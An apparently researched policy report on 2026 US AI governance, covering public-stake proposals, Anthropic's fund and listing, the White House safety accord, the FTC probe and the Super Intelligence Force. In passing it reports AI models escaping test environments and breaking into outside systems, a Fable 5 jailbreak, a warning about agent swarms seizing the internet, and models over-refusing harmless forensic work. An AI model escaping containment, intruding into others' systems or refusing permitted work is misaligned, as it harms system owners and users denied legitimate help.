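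Trump said he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on economics. Both agreed that the public should share in the profits, but Sanders also wanted the public to have power over the companies. Under Sanders's plan, the president would nominate seven commissioners from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions it thought harmful. Sanders said the public must be able to slow AI down, whereas under Trump's version the public would gain most if the companies grew as fast as possible.

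The two plans also differ greatly in what people would receive. At the valuations Sanders used, a 5% stake in the same companies would be worth about $700 billion and would pay each person roughly $100 a year at the same payout rate. To make its payments, either fund would have to receive dividends from the companies or keep selling shares.

Altman asked to meet Sanders and spent nearly an hour in his office in early June. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman said he could not support a 50% stake but wanted to help promote the general idea. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, agreed with Sanders on 50% and dismissed smaller stakes as "tip money". Mollenkamp thought the bill was unlikely to become law under the Republicans. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, Sanders will have to introduce it again.

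### Sharing the gains

Supporters of a public stake argue that AI companies built their products from material that the public created, including the writing used to train their models. They often cite Alaska, which puts part of its oil revenue into a state-owned fund and pays residents a dividend every year. A similar fund for AI would benefit people who own no shares, including those who lose work to AI. It might also make AI more popular. NOTUS cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

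These are good arguments for sharing the money, but the government could also share it through taxes. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance, responded to the idea of a stake with "JUST. TAX. THEM." Sanders counters that the stock is "far more valuable" than the profits, Thomson Reuters reported. Investors were pricing these companies on earnings expected years later. A shareholder benefits from that expectation immediately, while a tax on profits raises money only when the profits arrive. Ownership therefore has a financial advantage, at least while share prices hold up.

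### The government as owner, reviewer and customer

The main objection is that the government would own part of companies whose products it also reviews and buys. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, told NOTUS that officials might become less willing to make or enforce safety rules that "could reduce the value" of the government's investment. Axios calculated that a 2% stake in a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion. If officials delayed the company's new model and its shares fell by 10%, the government's stake would lose $6 billion in value.

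Government purchasing would raise a similar problem. In 2026 the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's models partly with OpenAI's. If the government had owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, such contracts would have raised the value of the government's shares. Anthropic could then have argued in court that it was competing with a company the government partly owned. OpenAI wanted the other AI companies to give up similar stakes, which would remove most of this favouritism but still leave the government with an interest in the whole industry's growth.

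Many conservatives objected to ownership itself. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, commenting on the Intel model, warned that the government would begin to care more about whether "its investment pays off" than about the public interest. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, saw it as the government picking preferred companies. David Sacks worried about what Democrats might do with the shares once in power. His concern is reasonable, because a later president could vote shares that the current one had promised not to vote, unless the terms prevented it. NOTUS also noted that part-ownership would increase the pressure to bail a company out.

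An independent fund with non-voting shares would address some of these objections. Officials could not use the shares to direct a company, and the people reviewing models would not manage the investment. But the fund would lack the control that Sanders wanted, and a president who had promised voters an annual payment would still have reason to protect share prices.

### OpenAI's offer of 5%

The conflict became more concrete in early July, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of the company. GPT-5.6 was still in restricted preview, so OpenAI was discussing a gift of shares with the administration that was deciding when it could release its best models. A source told Axios that the talks were very preliminary. The shares might have gone into "Trump accounts", the government's investment accounts for children, or another fund open to American households.

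Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt, and one who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" to win favour. David Sherman of io.net, a cloud computing company, said a government stake would act as a stamp of approval for one AI company. The timing supports the investors' suspicion, but Altman first raised the idea more than a year before officials asked OpenAI to hold back a model, so he evidently did not invent it to get GPT-5.6 released. By July, however, he had an additional reason to press it.

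### Anthropic's fund and its share listing

The closest thing to a public stake came from Anthropic, without government involvement. On 18 October, the company committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to its stockholders' approval. The board can add another 2% for every 50% by which the company's value rises above a set baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups directly, such as workers whose jobs AI has affected.

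Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, counts the fund among AI companies' efforts to head off public hostility. The fund is similar in size to OpenAI's offer, but Anthropic owns it outright, so Americans hold no shares through it, cannot vote on how it spends its money and have no right to a payment. Slashdot's *Anthropic Announces 'Public Benefit Fund', Committing 5% of Its Shares* (2026) quotes Elon Musk's advice to give the shares "directly to the public" instead. Musk promised one SpaceX share "to every kid in America" in 2027, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

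Trump's idea was not part of the terms of Anthropic's stock market listing in November. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes separate classes of shares for public investors, business partners, employees, the founders and the trust that elects most of the board, but none for the government. A single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of the remaining directors. If the government had received 5% of the ordinary shares, it would have had a valuable investment but almost no control.

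Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November. Two of its suppliers, Google and the chip company Broadcom, bought about $10 billion and $1 billion of stock respectively, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Some Americans did gain indirectly. Before the listing, Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* had pointed out that large public pension plans would profit from it long before any of the proposals for a national fund took effect. At least one foreign government also stood to gain, because Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, already owned shares in Anthropic and planned to stay invested, according to EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

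## The FTC investigation and the Super Intelligence Force

By September 2026 the Commerce Department had reconciled with Anthropic. On 1 September Axios asked Howard Lutnick, who had forced the company's two newest models offline in June, whether he trusted Dario Amodei. Lutnick said yes, but spoke mainly about the company: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." Axios's report the next day, Curi (2026), *Lutnick*, credits much of the recovery to Tom Brown, another Anthropic founder. Brown had spoken several times with Lutnick and Sean Cairncross. On 2 September Lutnick introduced him to G20 ministers in North Carolina, where Brown praised a Trump post supporting data centres.

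Lutnick was praising Anthropic for its cooperation, but he spoke for only part of the government. The Pentagon was still defending its designation of the company as a supply chain risk, and it won in the D.C. Circuit on 25 September. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had also begun investigating Anthropic that summer, but the investigation was not yet public.

### A summer of incidents

Several AI companies had admitted by then that their models had broken into other people's computers during tests. The best-known case was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) states that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into outside systems without permission. Meta also disclosed an incident.

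In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He warned that within six to twelve months an AI model might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed, while Mark Zuckerberg did not.

On 14 September, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He and several cabinet members portrayed calls for a slowdown as a "SICK conspiracy" to let China overtake the United States, according to Yildirim's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

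The companies themselves had reported models breaking into computers, and someone can reasonably worry about that while doubting that AI will wipe out humanity. Trump seems to have accepted that the government needed to respond, because in the same month he announced that he would create an "AI Force" and appoint a new AI czar. He gave few details at the time.

### The accord of 29 September

Trump met the heads of the industry at the White House on Tuesday 29 September. Six people signed a document with him:

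- Dario Amodei for Anthropic;
- Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president;
- Sundar Pichai for Google;
- Mark Zuckerberg for Meta;
- Elon Musk for xAI;
- Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

While Altman was giving the main speech at an OpenAI event that day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

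Trump posted the agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on his social network, Truth Social. It has one page of text and one of signatures. The title uses the name Trump now prefers for the technology. Under an executive order that he signed that day, federal agencies must also write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control. Mascellino describes them as follows:

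1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release. This covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and the company should make sure that its models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
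4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the signatories committed to them without waiting for legislation.

The accord covers more than the government's other arrangements in two respects. Executive Order 14409 defines covered models only by their cyber abilities, while the accord also names biological and chemical risks. The unpublished review framework reportedly applies to models that are nearly ready for release, while the accord covers monitoring throughout training. Models had broken out during internal tests, sometimes long before release, and a company that monitored them throughout training would be more likely to notice a breakout.

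### What "self-regulation" meant

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". He compared it to "a constitution" and said he saw "tremendous self-policing" in the industry, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The companies' promises under the accord created no new legal duties.

Banks use a similar structure of internal controls, internal checks, outside audit and board oversight, but they also answer to government supervisors, who can inspect their records and order changes. The accord has no such supervisor. Published accounts mention no deadline for setting up the four layers, no duty to publish an auditor's findings or send them to the government, and no penalty. They also do not explain who chooses the auditor. If the company does, it can look for a lenient one. The industry has also not yet agreed on the standards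 an auditor would apply.

Amodei and David Sacks, who still advised Trump on AI, disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Amodei called it only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

Vice President JD Vance was more demanding later that day. He said the companies "have to build products that are safe and good for American consumers" and suggested that the Justice Department and the FTC could enforce existing law if they did not. His position is compatible with Trump's praise for self-policing, although Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026) contrasts the two. A government can refuse to write special rules for an industry and still apply the consumer law that covers every business. The next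 morning it became clear that the FTC was already doing so.

### The FTC investigation becomes public

The New York Post first reported the investigation on Wednesday 30 September, saying it had been going on for months. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation on the record that day but declined to say more, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that it began in the summer. It may have begun after OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July, but no report gives an exact start date.

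The FTC began its investigation months before the accord, so it was not reacting to the signing or to the companies' promises there. Raw Story presented the investigation as awkward for Trump, who had just praised the industry for policing itself. It is unclear whether Trump knew about the investigation when he spoke.

The FTC said it was also looking at other AI companies but did not name them. Nothing public ties the investigation to Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported that the FTC was also investigating METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and had published one of the reports on the Hugging Face incident.

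METR may be more of a witness than a suspect, though the FTC has not said which. It sells no chatbot to the public, but it has had inside access to models and incidents, and its records could show whether a company described its own tests accurately. METR's role in the investigation matters for the accord, which relies on outside evaluators, because a small nonprofit may hesitate to take on that work if it then has to spend months answering government lawyers.

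### Unfair and deceptive practices

The FTC enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in almost every industry, but it has no special power over AI.

A practice is deceptive if a company's statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about a point that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

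A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. A company can therefore break the law without making a false statement.

Suppose an AI company advertises that it tests every new model in a sealed environment. Its engineers warn their managers that the environment is not sealed, and during a later test a model gets out and copies files from a hospital's computers. The FTC could bring a deception case by comparing the advertisement with the warnings, if customers cared about the claim. An unfairness case would be harder because the FTC would have to show that the hospital's patients suffered a substantial injury, and the company would reply that the patients were never its customers and that it had fixed the flaw.

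Most of the known incidents happened during tests and affected other organisations, so deception is probably the more promising theory. It might also give the accord some legal effect, because the FTC has often treated broken public promises, such as those in privacy policies, as deceptive practices. A company that signed the accord and advertised that it had all four layers of control, but never built them, could face the same charge. The FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them, and signing the accord may be too vague a claim on its own.

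The FTC can gather evidence by sending a company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that can require it to hand over documents, answer written questions and send people to testify under oath. The company can ask the commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

An FTC investigation alone cannot stop a company from releasing a model. The agency would have to bring a case or reach a settlement. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites ABC News as reporting that FTC investigations can end in civil penalties. For a first breach of the general ban, though, the agency usually obtains an order requiring the company to change its conduct, and fines follow if the company disobeys.

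### The demands of 14 October

The FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on Wednesday 14 October. Axios, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that each was more than 50 pages long. The FTC requested marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. That combination fits a deception case, because investigators could compare what the companies told the public with what they knew.

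The same source said the FTC planned to make top AI executives testify and later send demands to outside AI organisations. METR would be an obvious candidate for these demands.

*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News but would not discuss them. It is therefore certain that the investigation and the two subpoenas exist, but the subpoenas' contents and the plan to question executives rest on a single anonymous source. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC", and the early reports included no statement from Anthropic.

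The FTC had questioned both companies before. In July 2023 it sent OpenAI a 20-page demand about risks to people's reputations and personal data, according to giga.law's *FTC Opens Consumer Protection Investigation of ChatGPT's Maker, OpenAI*. In January 2024 it ordered Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft to provide information about their partnerships. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of an offence. In September 2025, under its current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, the FTC looked into the effects of chatbots on children. Ferguson said then that the country also had to keep "its role as a global leader" in AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025).

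The October demands are closer to the 2023 investigation than to the 2024 study. The FTC uses civil investigative demands to find out whether a company has broken the law and, Axios noted, to prepare for possible litigation. Issuing them does not mean a case is likely. By early December there appeared to be no public report of a complaint, a settlement or an executive's testimony.

OpenAI faced a second consumer case when a group of state attorneys general sued it on the same Wednesday, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of ChatGPT. Axios did not report any coordination between the states and the FTC.

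### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Sunday 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Yildirim, citing The Wall Street Journal, names three vice chairs:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce.

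Vance, Pete Hegseth, Scott Bessent and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, were also expected to join. Michael had written the memo that called Anthropic a "hostile party", and Hegseth had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Lutnick, who had just said he trusted Anthropic, was not among the reported members.

Trump's announcement tasked the force with coordinating federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI while protecting "the interests" of all Americans, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). The force would also handle the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure.

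Clayton told the Journal that the force has 120 days to work out how much responsibility the federal government should take for AI development, including how far existing law applies and what Congress should do. If the 120 days began with the announcement, they end on 1 February 2027.

Clayton had already taken a side in the central dispute of the autumn. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Journal, arguing that a country in the lead could deal with AI's dangers better than one that had fallen behind. The argument is serious because a slowdown in the United States would not bind Chinese developers. But it treats speed itself as a safety measure and barely addresses the incidents that American companies caused while they were ahead.

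### A mandate with no cited law

A president can create a task force without Congress, but only Congress can give it the power to make binding rules for private companies. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the Super Intelligence Force has that power. Its influence comes from its members, who control investigations, military contracts and intelligence agencies.

Even so, Axios reported that within its first week the force announced an "industry-wide mandate" in response to Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. AI companies had to notify the government immediately when an incident occurred and repair the fault. Less than six weeks earlier, Lutnick had declared Anthropic "back on the right side".

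The mandate went further than the accord of 29 September, in which the companies had agreed to find and fix problems under the oversight of their own boards. Ten days later, the government wanted them to report each problem immediately. Neither Axios nor Stanciuc cites a law behind the mandate or a penalty for ignoring it. A company probably could not be fined just for failing to report, but it would risk a subpoena or the loss of government sales. The force used the same kind of pressure that had made OpenAI accept customer-by-customer approval in June.

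The force planned to meet on 15 October, the day after the FTC sent its demands. By early December it had apparently not published any recommendations and had about two months left to do so.

### Ferguson's two positions

Ferguson leads the FTC, which is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, and he helps run a task force that works with both companies. The force cannot have ordered the investigation, because the FTC opened it in the summer, before the force existed. The FTC sent the subpoenas ten days after Ferguson's appointment, but Capelouto and Gold had reported on 30 September that it expected to send them within weeks.

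The chairman's double role could still affect what happens next. Congress designed the FTC as an independent commission, but the force exists partly to keep American companies ahead of China. A chairman who has accepted that goal may hesitate to seek an order that slows down the two leading companies. He might also settle quickly if the White House wanted good relations with them.

The investigation could equally become a way to enforce arrangements that are supposed to be voluntary. An executive waiting to hear whether the FTC would sue would find it difficult to refuse a request from a task force with Ferguson as vice chair, even if he made no threat. Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that the Commerce Department had "tools" for uncooperative developers, and the FTC's subpoenas gave the administration another.

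A more practical problem is that the FTC could use a company's incident reports to build a case against it. The October mandate requires companies to tell the government immediately when they discover a break-in, so the most honest companies would supply the most evidence. Aviation regulators faced a similar problem and gave some protection from penalties to pilots who promptly report their own mistakes. No such protection appears in coverage of the mandate, and without it a company's lawyers may advise it to write as little as possible.

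The law generally bars the FTC from showing outsiders material it obtains through a civil investigative demand without the company's consent, with exceptions for Congress and law enforcement agencies. Ferguson should therefore not be able to pass Anthropic's internal documents to Michael for use in the Pentagon dispute.

There are also good reasons for him to sit on the force. The FTC has far less experience with frontier models than the intelligence agencies, and companies benefit when agencies do not make conflicting demands. The problem would largely disappear if he left decisions about the two companies to his colleagues, but no report mentions such an arrangement.

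Ferguson appears to favour punishing particular offences under old laws over writing new ones, and the investigation fits that approach. He has said that companies should not release unsafe AI systems, but at a Reuters event in late September he warned that established companies might use new regulation to "build a wall and a moat" around their technology. Raw Story pointed out that the investigation also lets the administration argue that Congress has less need to pass a new law, because the FTC can already investigate AI companies.

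### Trump's statements in November

In early November Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. He added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

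Trump's tone had changed since September. He had previously dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a hoax, but he now accepted that there was some risk and had set up a task force to manage it.

The two November statements are consistent if "guardrails" means voluntary commitments, government testing by agreement and existing law, while "robust regulation" means new AI-specific legal requirements. There is good evidence that the administration thinks in these terms. Trump wrote in the opening of Executive Order 14409 that the country leads because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and on the day of the accord he again vowed not to "stifle" AI. Vance and Ferguson preferred to rely on existing laws.

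But the June order objects only to "overly burdensome" regulation, so it leaves much more room for a modest law than "any form of robust regulation" does. The difference may be due to Trump's audience of foreign leaders, whose own rules can affect American companies.

The distinction is less useful as an account of what officials did to AI companies in 2026. Lutnick's June order cut off a product already on sale, with only hours of warning and criminal penalties for violations. That month officials also approved OpenAI's customers one by one, and in October the force announced its reporting mandate. A company might well find these measures more burdensome than a law with a published threshold, a fixed review period and a right of appeal. Trump's statements describe a fairly steady policy towards new legislation but leave out how his officials used their existing powers.

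Trump's condition about China is also vague. Almost any safeguard causes some delay, and he did not say how large a lead the country should keep or who would measure it. Officials could cite the condition to reject a 30-day review or to accept a much longer one. Clayton's group may have to be more specific when it reports on the government's responsibilities early in 2027.

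## How companies, Congress and foreign customers responded

In late June 2026 Trump's allies in the technology industry began to argue in public about whether officials should control access to new models. Members of Congress from both parties pressed the administration for answers over the following months, and foreign governments discussed depending less on American AI. Companies and legislators proposed several laws to replace case-by-case decisions, but by early December Congress had apparently passed none of them.

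### The split among Trump's technology allies

After the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, David Sacks warned on X against abandoning the "pro-innovation" strategy that Trump had declared in 2025 was the way to win the global AI race. He wrote that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril." Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* described a movement splitting over whether national security mattered more than staying ahead of China.

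Two weeks earlier Sacks had defended the export order against Anthropic. He wrote that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once the company fixed the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. The two positions are consistent if he saw the order as an emergency measure for one faulty product. OpenAI had no comparable fault to fix, and officials were asking it to hold back a model only because it was powerful.

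Aaron Levie, who runs the cloud storage company Box, told Axios that such requests could slow American progress. AI companies improve quickly because they keep overtaking one another, and a lab has less reason to hurry if officials may hold its next model for weeks. Chinese developers face no such delay. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" and expected investors to value the labs lower. AI governance adviser Kevin Bankston said, "This is how you crash the U.S. AI market." Anthropic was still able to sell shares to the public in November.

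Other executives complained to Politico, which reported on 26 June that some in the industry now missed Biden's approach. Two summaries of that report disagree about who called Trump's improvised oversight more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026) attributes the comparison to executives at frontier AI companies, while PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) attributes it to Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to Biden. Both may have said it, but it would mean much more coming from executives whose industry had donated heavily to Trump than from someone who had worked for Biden.

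Khan also said that the administration's actions had produced "an almost complete moratorium on new releases", but Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were both generally available within two weeks. He argued more convincingly that officials had dismissed the risks for so long that they had not hired the experts they needed, and so were approving models through an opaque, "almost vibes-based system".

Companies were careful about saying such things themselves. An adviser to several large labs told Politico that the labs were "walking on eggshells", because a company that pressed the White House for answers might get an export order instead. This makes their public praise for the government hard to interpret. By 10 July the companies and the administration were congratulating each other on their cooperation. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that this hid a scramble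 and negotiations with agencies that sometimes disagreed with each other.

Some people defended the interventions. Dan Shipper, whose company Every sells AI subscriptions, told Axios that government involvement was "actually super important", though officials still had to balance safety against broad access. A White House official said in early July that the recent work with companies was "delivering results", according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Even before the June order, some senior officials had wanted tighter restrictions. TechCentral.ie (2026), relaying a May Politico report, placed Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael in that White House camp.

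Many of the critics also wanted rules. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, which represents some of the leading AI companies, asked for "a formal process" in place of one-off licences. They objected to the unpredictability, whereas Sacks objected to the restrictions themselves.

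ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that technology executives were asking in September for regulation that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to provide. A month later, after Trump had called on the industry to police itself, founders and venture capitalists at a San Francisco conference were, by contrast, "ebullient", according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). Most startups do not train frontier models, so they had lost little from the June restrictions and could expect to gain little from a law that made reviews predictable.

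### The letter from five senators

On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials, including Howard Lutnick, Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York led the group, which also included Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly. The senators accepted that the administration might have had real security concerns in June. But according to CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks*, they thought it had been too passive about OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and had overstepped with Fable 5.

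A group of House members had already asked Lutnick about his export powers in June. The senators covered the whole system. Their letter contains nine questions, which fall under five headings:

- **Standards.** How do officials decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, and how do they distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability? How will they treat companies with comparable models consistently?
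- **Legal authority.** Which laws will the administration use, and will it again apply export controls to foreigners inside the United States? What allows officials to demand changes to a model while threatening a penalty?
- **Deciding agencies.** Who evaluates a model, who makes the decision, and can independent experts take part in the testing?
- **Recourse.** Does a company get notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal?
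- **Side effects.** How will officials avoid cutting off harmless users, and do their actions encourage customers to adopt Chinese models?

The senators' question about the changes officials demanded is probably the most awkward for the administration. No public document shows which of Anthropic's June concessions officials had required. The senators asked how the administration documents such demands under federal records and freedom of information laws. If officials set the terms only by phone, another company cannot tell what it would have to do in the same position, and a court would have little to review.

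The senators requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. That deadline passed in early September, and no reply appears to have become public by early December, though officials may have answered privately. Democrats continued to raise questions, and on 6 October two Democratic senators were asking how far the industry had influenced the unpublished review framework, according to Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

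Republicans also wrote letters, mostly seeking more oversight. On 5 August Senator Jim Banks of Indiana asked Bessent about models that companies had built but not released. His office's *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026) notes that several days passed before anyone identified an OpenAI model as the source of the Hugging Face break-in. Todd Young, Indiana's other Republican senator, warned in September that AI-enabled attacks could hit hospitals and electric grids (Gold, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*, 2026).

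After Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, Republican Mike Rounds joined Democrat Maria Cantwell in urging Clayton and Michael Kratsios to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber defence (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). The two parties therefore agreed on more than the August letter alone suggests. Gillibrand's group focused more on limiting officials' discretion, and Banks on letting the government see inside the labs, but a single law could do both.

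### Whether restrictions push customers to Chinese models

Gillibrand said the administration's policy was "pushing the world to Chinese alternatives". The argument is that customers who cannot rely on a supplier will plan to do without it.

Suppose a hospital group in Toronto builds its scheduling software on Fable 5 and loses access to the model overnight on 12 June. It could switch to another American model, since Anthropic's older ones and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed online, but an American official could restrict those too. An open model is safer in this respect, because the group could keep running its own copy whatever the US government decided. Many of the best open models are Chinese. Once the group's engineers have made the software work with a Chinese back-up, they can easily move everyday tasks to it as well, especially if it costs less.

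The first of the senators' two pieces of evidence was that the share price of a Chinese AI lab roughly doubled after the June order. The lab was on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. The rise may show that investors expected the lab to win customers, but it does not show that the lab had won any. The senators also did not compare the rise with changes in other Chinese technology shares.

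The senators' second example involved an actual user, Hugging Face, which turned to a Chinese model while investigating the July break-in because American frontier models refused to help with much of the forensic work. Those refusals came from the models' safeguards, not a government shutdown. The senators linked the safeguards to the government by suggesting that American labs were "overcorrecting" under official pressure. That is plausible for Anthropic, whose new classifier made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests. But both Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted cybersecurity requests before June for their own reasons, so officials are only partly to blame.

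Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the senators had missed the main reasons for Chinese AI adoption. He told Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, that "cost and fine-tunability are the drivers." Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge a premium for their best models, which many companies do not need. A company's engineers can also fine-tune an open-weight model by training it further for a particular job. American labs usually keep the weights of their best models to themselves, so customers cannot adapt them as freely.

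DoorDash, the American food delivery company, illustrates Bresnick's point. Gioino reports that its leaders plan to keep the most sensitive work with an American provider and move routine analysis to Chinese open-weight models, which are much cheaper. This suggests that price matters more to DoorDash than the risk of losing access. If it mainly feared the government shutting down American models, it would want a non-American back-up for its most critical tasks.

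Bresnick acknowledged the senators' concern, saying that Trump's "helter-skelter approach" had a chilling effect on the industry and helped China present itself as the responsible supplier. But he added that Chinese policy was also unpredictable, and that officials in Beijing were reportedly debating whether to deny foreigners access to the country's most advanced models. A customer that had already downloaded a model could keep using it but might never get the next version. This weakens the case for adopting a Chinese model as a long-term replacement more than the case for keeping one as an emergency backup.

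Usage data could help separate the two explanations, but little of it is public. In late June, Axios reported that use of Chinese open models had surged in the preceding weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Several Chinese models were near the top of its rankings. Axios linked the surge to companies' efforts to cut costs, but the shutdown of Fable 5 happened in the same month, so the timing fits either explanation.

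Nobody appears to have published usage data broken down by customer and date, which would help distinguish the effect of the restrictions from that of price. If the restrictions drove the growth of Chinese models, those models should have gained most among former Fable users and customers outside the United States, with a jump after 12 June and perhaps a partial reversal once Fable returned. If price drove it, growth should have begun earlier and been strongest in high-volume routine work. OpenRouter is also an imperfect sample, because its customers can change models unusually easily and its figures leave out companies that run downloaded models on their own machines.

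The available evidence better supports Bresnick's explanation of why American companies already use Chinese models. The senators' argument is stronger as a prediction about foreign customers, who had no influence over the June order and had more reason to expect another one.

### The reaction abroad

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warned against relying too much on certain models on 14 June, within two days of the shutdown. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said, as quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). A country could follow that advice by adding suppliers without giving up American ones.

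At the G7 summit later that week, leaders talked a lot about "tech sovereignty", the ability to run essential technology without depending on foreign companies. Axios reported that they also knew they could not rely only on their own models and ignore the world's leading ones. AI executives at the summit raised another possibility with Trump, which Chris Lehane of OpenAI described as a global forum for AI standards.

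This movement began before the June order, which strengthened it. The European Union had launched its own tech sovereignty initiative early that month, before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, with plans for many more data centres and much more chip production. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president in charge, said Europe wanted to avoid "risky dependencies" on a single company or country. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* traces European distrust back through the Snowden leaks about American surveillance and two rulings in which the EU's highest court struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Brookings argues that the embargo worsened this long-running dispute because it "brands allies as adversaries".

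Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, gave businesses a similar warning. It called the order the first case of a government blocking an AI model that customers were already using, and it expected more. It advised businesses to treat "unpredictable government interventions" as an operational risk, alongside the ordinary risk that a supplier's product fails. Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, replied that the administration was balancing innovation against security concerns that also affected America's allies.

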